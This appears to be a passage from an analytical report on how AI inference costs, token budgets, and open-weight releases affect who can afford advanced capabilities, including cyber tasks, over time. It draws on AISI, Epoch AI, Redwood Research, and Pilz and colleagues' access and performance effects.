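AISI made a fairer comparison using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about 45 times less. But these tasks are relatively easy for the models, and the saving may shrink or disappear on harder ones. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other hosts.

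Someone might be able to make up for a weaker model by running it more often, since one Opus run costs as much as 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheaper model had an independent 5% chance of completing a long task on each run, at least one of 71 runs would succeed 97% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per run, that would fall to 7%, and if the model could not do one of the steps at all, every run would fail. AISI's ten runs per model are too few to distinguish these cases well, since a model with a 5% chance would fail all ten about 60% of the time.

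In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 could do one kind of advanced cyber work for about $1,000 a task, which many individuals could afford.

### Models on consumer hardware

An actor can buy hardware and run an open-weight model at home instead of paying for every token. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any size after 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

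Epoch AI's lists of findings contained no newer estimate as of mid-November 2026. The old estimate may be too short for the tasks that matter most for misuse. Two of its four measures were sets of exam-style questions and a third was a ranking based on users' preferences, so the estimate is weak evidence about long tasks such as AISI's simulated network.

Buying a card isn't necessarily the cheapest option either. At AISI's prices, $2,500 would pay for about 29 long runs of Opus 4.6 or 2,100 of DeepSeek V4-Pro. For an occasional user, the main advantage of owning the hardware is not having to rely on any company's service.

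### What extra spending buys

As prices fall, people with small budgets can afford old capabilities, but people with more money can use the same models to do more. In the Lyptus Research tests that The Decoder reported, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised its cyber time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

If the capability threshold were an eight-hour horizon, this model would be above it for someone who could pay for ten million tokens but below it for someone who could pay for only two million. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the second person could afford ten million tokens after 8 to 12 months.

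Extra spending doesn't always help this much. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why costs rise. Longer tasks need more tokens, just as they need more hours from a person. Costs also rise as a task approaches the limit of a model's ability, because each further improvement takes more and more compute. Redwood Research expects a more capable model to reduce costs somewhat, but mainly to handle longer tasks before reaching that limit.

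Some evidence supports this. McFadyen and colleagues, cited by METR, found that newer models improved mainly by completing more kinds of task and doing so more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. A forecaster who tracks only the price of old capabilities would miss most of that improvement.

The cost of using the best model has risen even as older capabilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving record benchmark scores grew 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held the cost fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. The difference was much smaller in mathematics and software engineering. On AIME, a mathematics test, a 10-cent budget bought about the same performance as a $1 budget had three months earlier.

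Well-funded users are also spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. A benchmark run with a modest token limit may therefore greatly understate what a state or large company can do with the same model.

### When the best model depends on the budget

The best model may depend on the budget, because some models benefit more from extra tokens than others. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* tested four open-weight models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer.

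On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B did best with a limit of 256 tokens, solving 62% compared with 49% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, gpt-oss-20b did best, solving 95%. It probably needed more tokens to reason before answering.

The results on GPQA Diamond are less convincing, although they look more dramatic. Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the four models, scored highest at a limit of 512 tokens, but its 21% was below the 25% expected from guessing. The test marked an answer wrong if the model ran out of tokens before finishing it. Qwen-3-32B still ran out on 60% of these questions at the highest limit, so the ranking partly reflects how briefly each model answers.

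Raising the token limit occasionally turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Even among answers that models had time to finish, this happened on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and the test. The budget-limited frontier allows for this by counting the best result for at most B dollars, though a user who can't recognise the better answer won't always get that result.

These limits are tiny compared with the millions of tokens in AISI's tests, and the study compared models by tokens, not dollars. Llama-3.3-70B might lose its lead at low limits in a comparison by dollars if its tokens cost more than other models' tokens. A forecaster interested in a $100 budget should compare what each model can do for $100, including repeated attempts, because the model at the top of a general ranking may not be the best one at that price.

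### Why the top keeps moving

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same improvements can spread old capabilities and create new ones. Their theory concerns the cost of training models. If i is the amount someone invests in computing, hardware prices determine how many operations it buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance those operations produce:

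performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less money, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money produces better performance, which benefits large investors too. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of training data.

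Most misusers use models that someone else trained, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of running those models. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points of capability, and that prices fall by a factor of ten each year. The table compares someone who always spends $100 with two users who spend more.

| Year | Always spends $100 | Always spends $10,000 | Starts at $10,000 and spends ten times more each year |
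|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | 110 |

If the capability threshold is 70, both larger users are above it from the start and the small user reaches it two years later. By then, the user who still spends $10,000 has reached 90, so the gap between them has not changed.

If the largest users keep spending more, the small user falls further behind. The small user reaches 70 two years after the fastest-growing user, but reaches 90 only in year 4, three years after that user did. In general, if the cost of frontier performance grows by a factor of g each year, the small user's delay grows by

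ln(g) / ln(k) years per year.

With g = 3 and k = 10, the delay grows by almost six months a year. It can't grow like this forever, because even the largest users eventually run out of money. Pilz and colleagues note that a ceiling on useful performance would also let smaller actors catch up. If a task needs only 70 points, an actor with 110 has no advantage over one with 70.

According to this theory, the largest investors usually develop dangerous capabilities first, and others gain them later. In the meantime, those investors can use their stronger models for defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where defence could remain much harder than attack even with a better model.

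The time available for defence depends partly on what developers publish. Without the weights, a small actor who wants its own copy has to wait until training an equally capable model becomes affordable. Once the weights are public, the actor only has to pay to run the model, which cost $1.19 for 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro.
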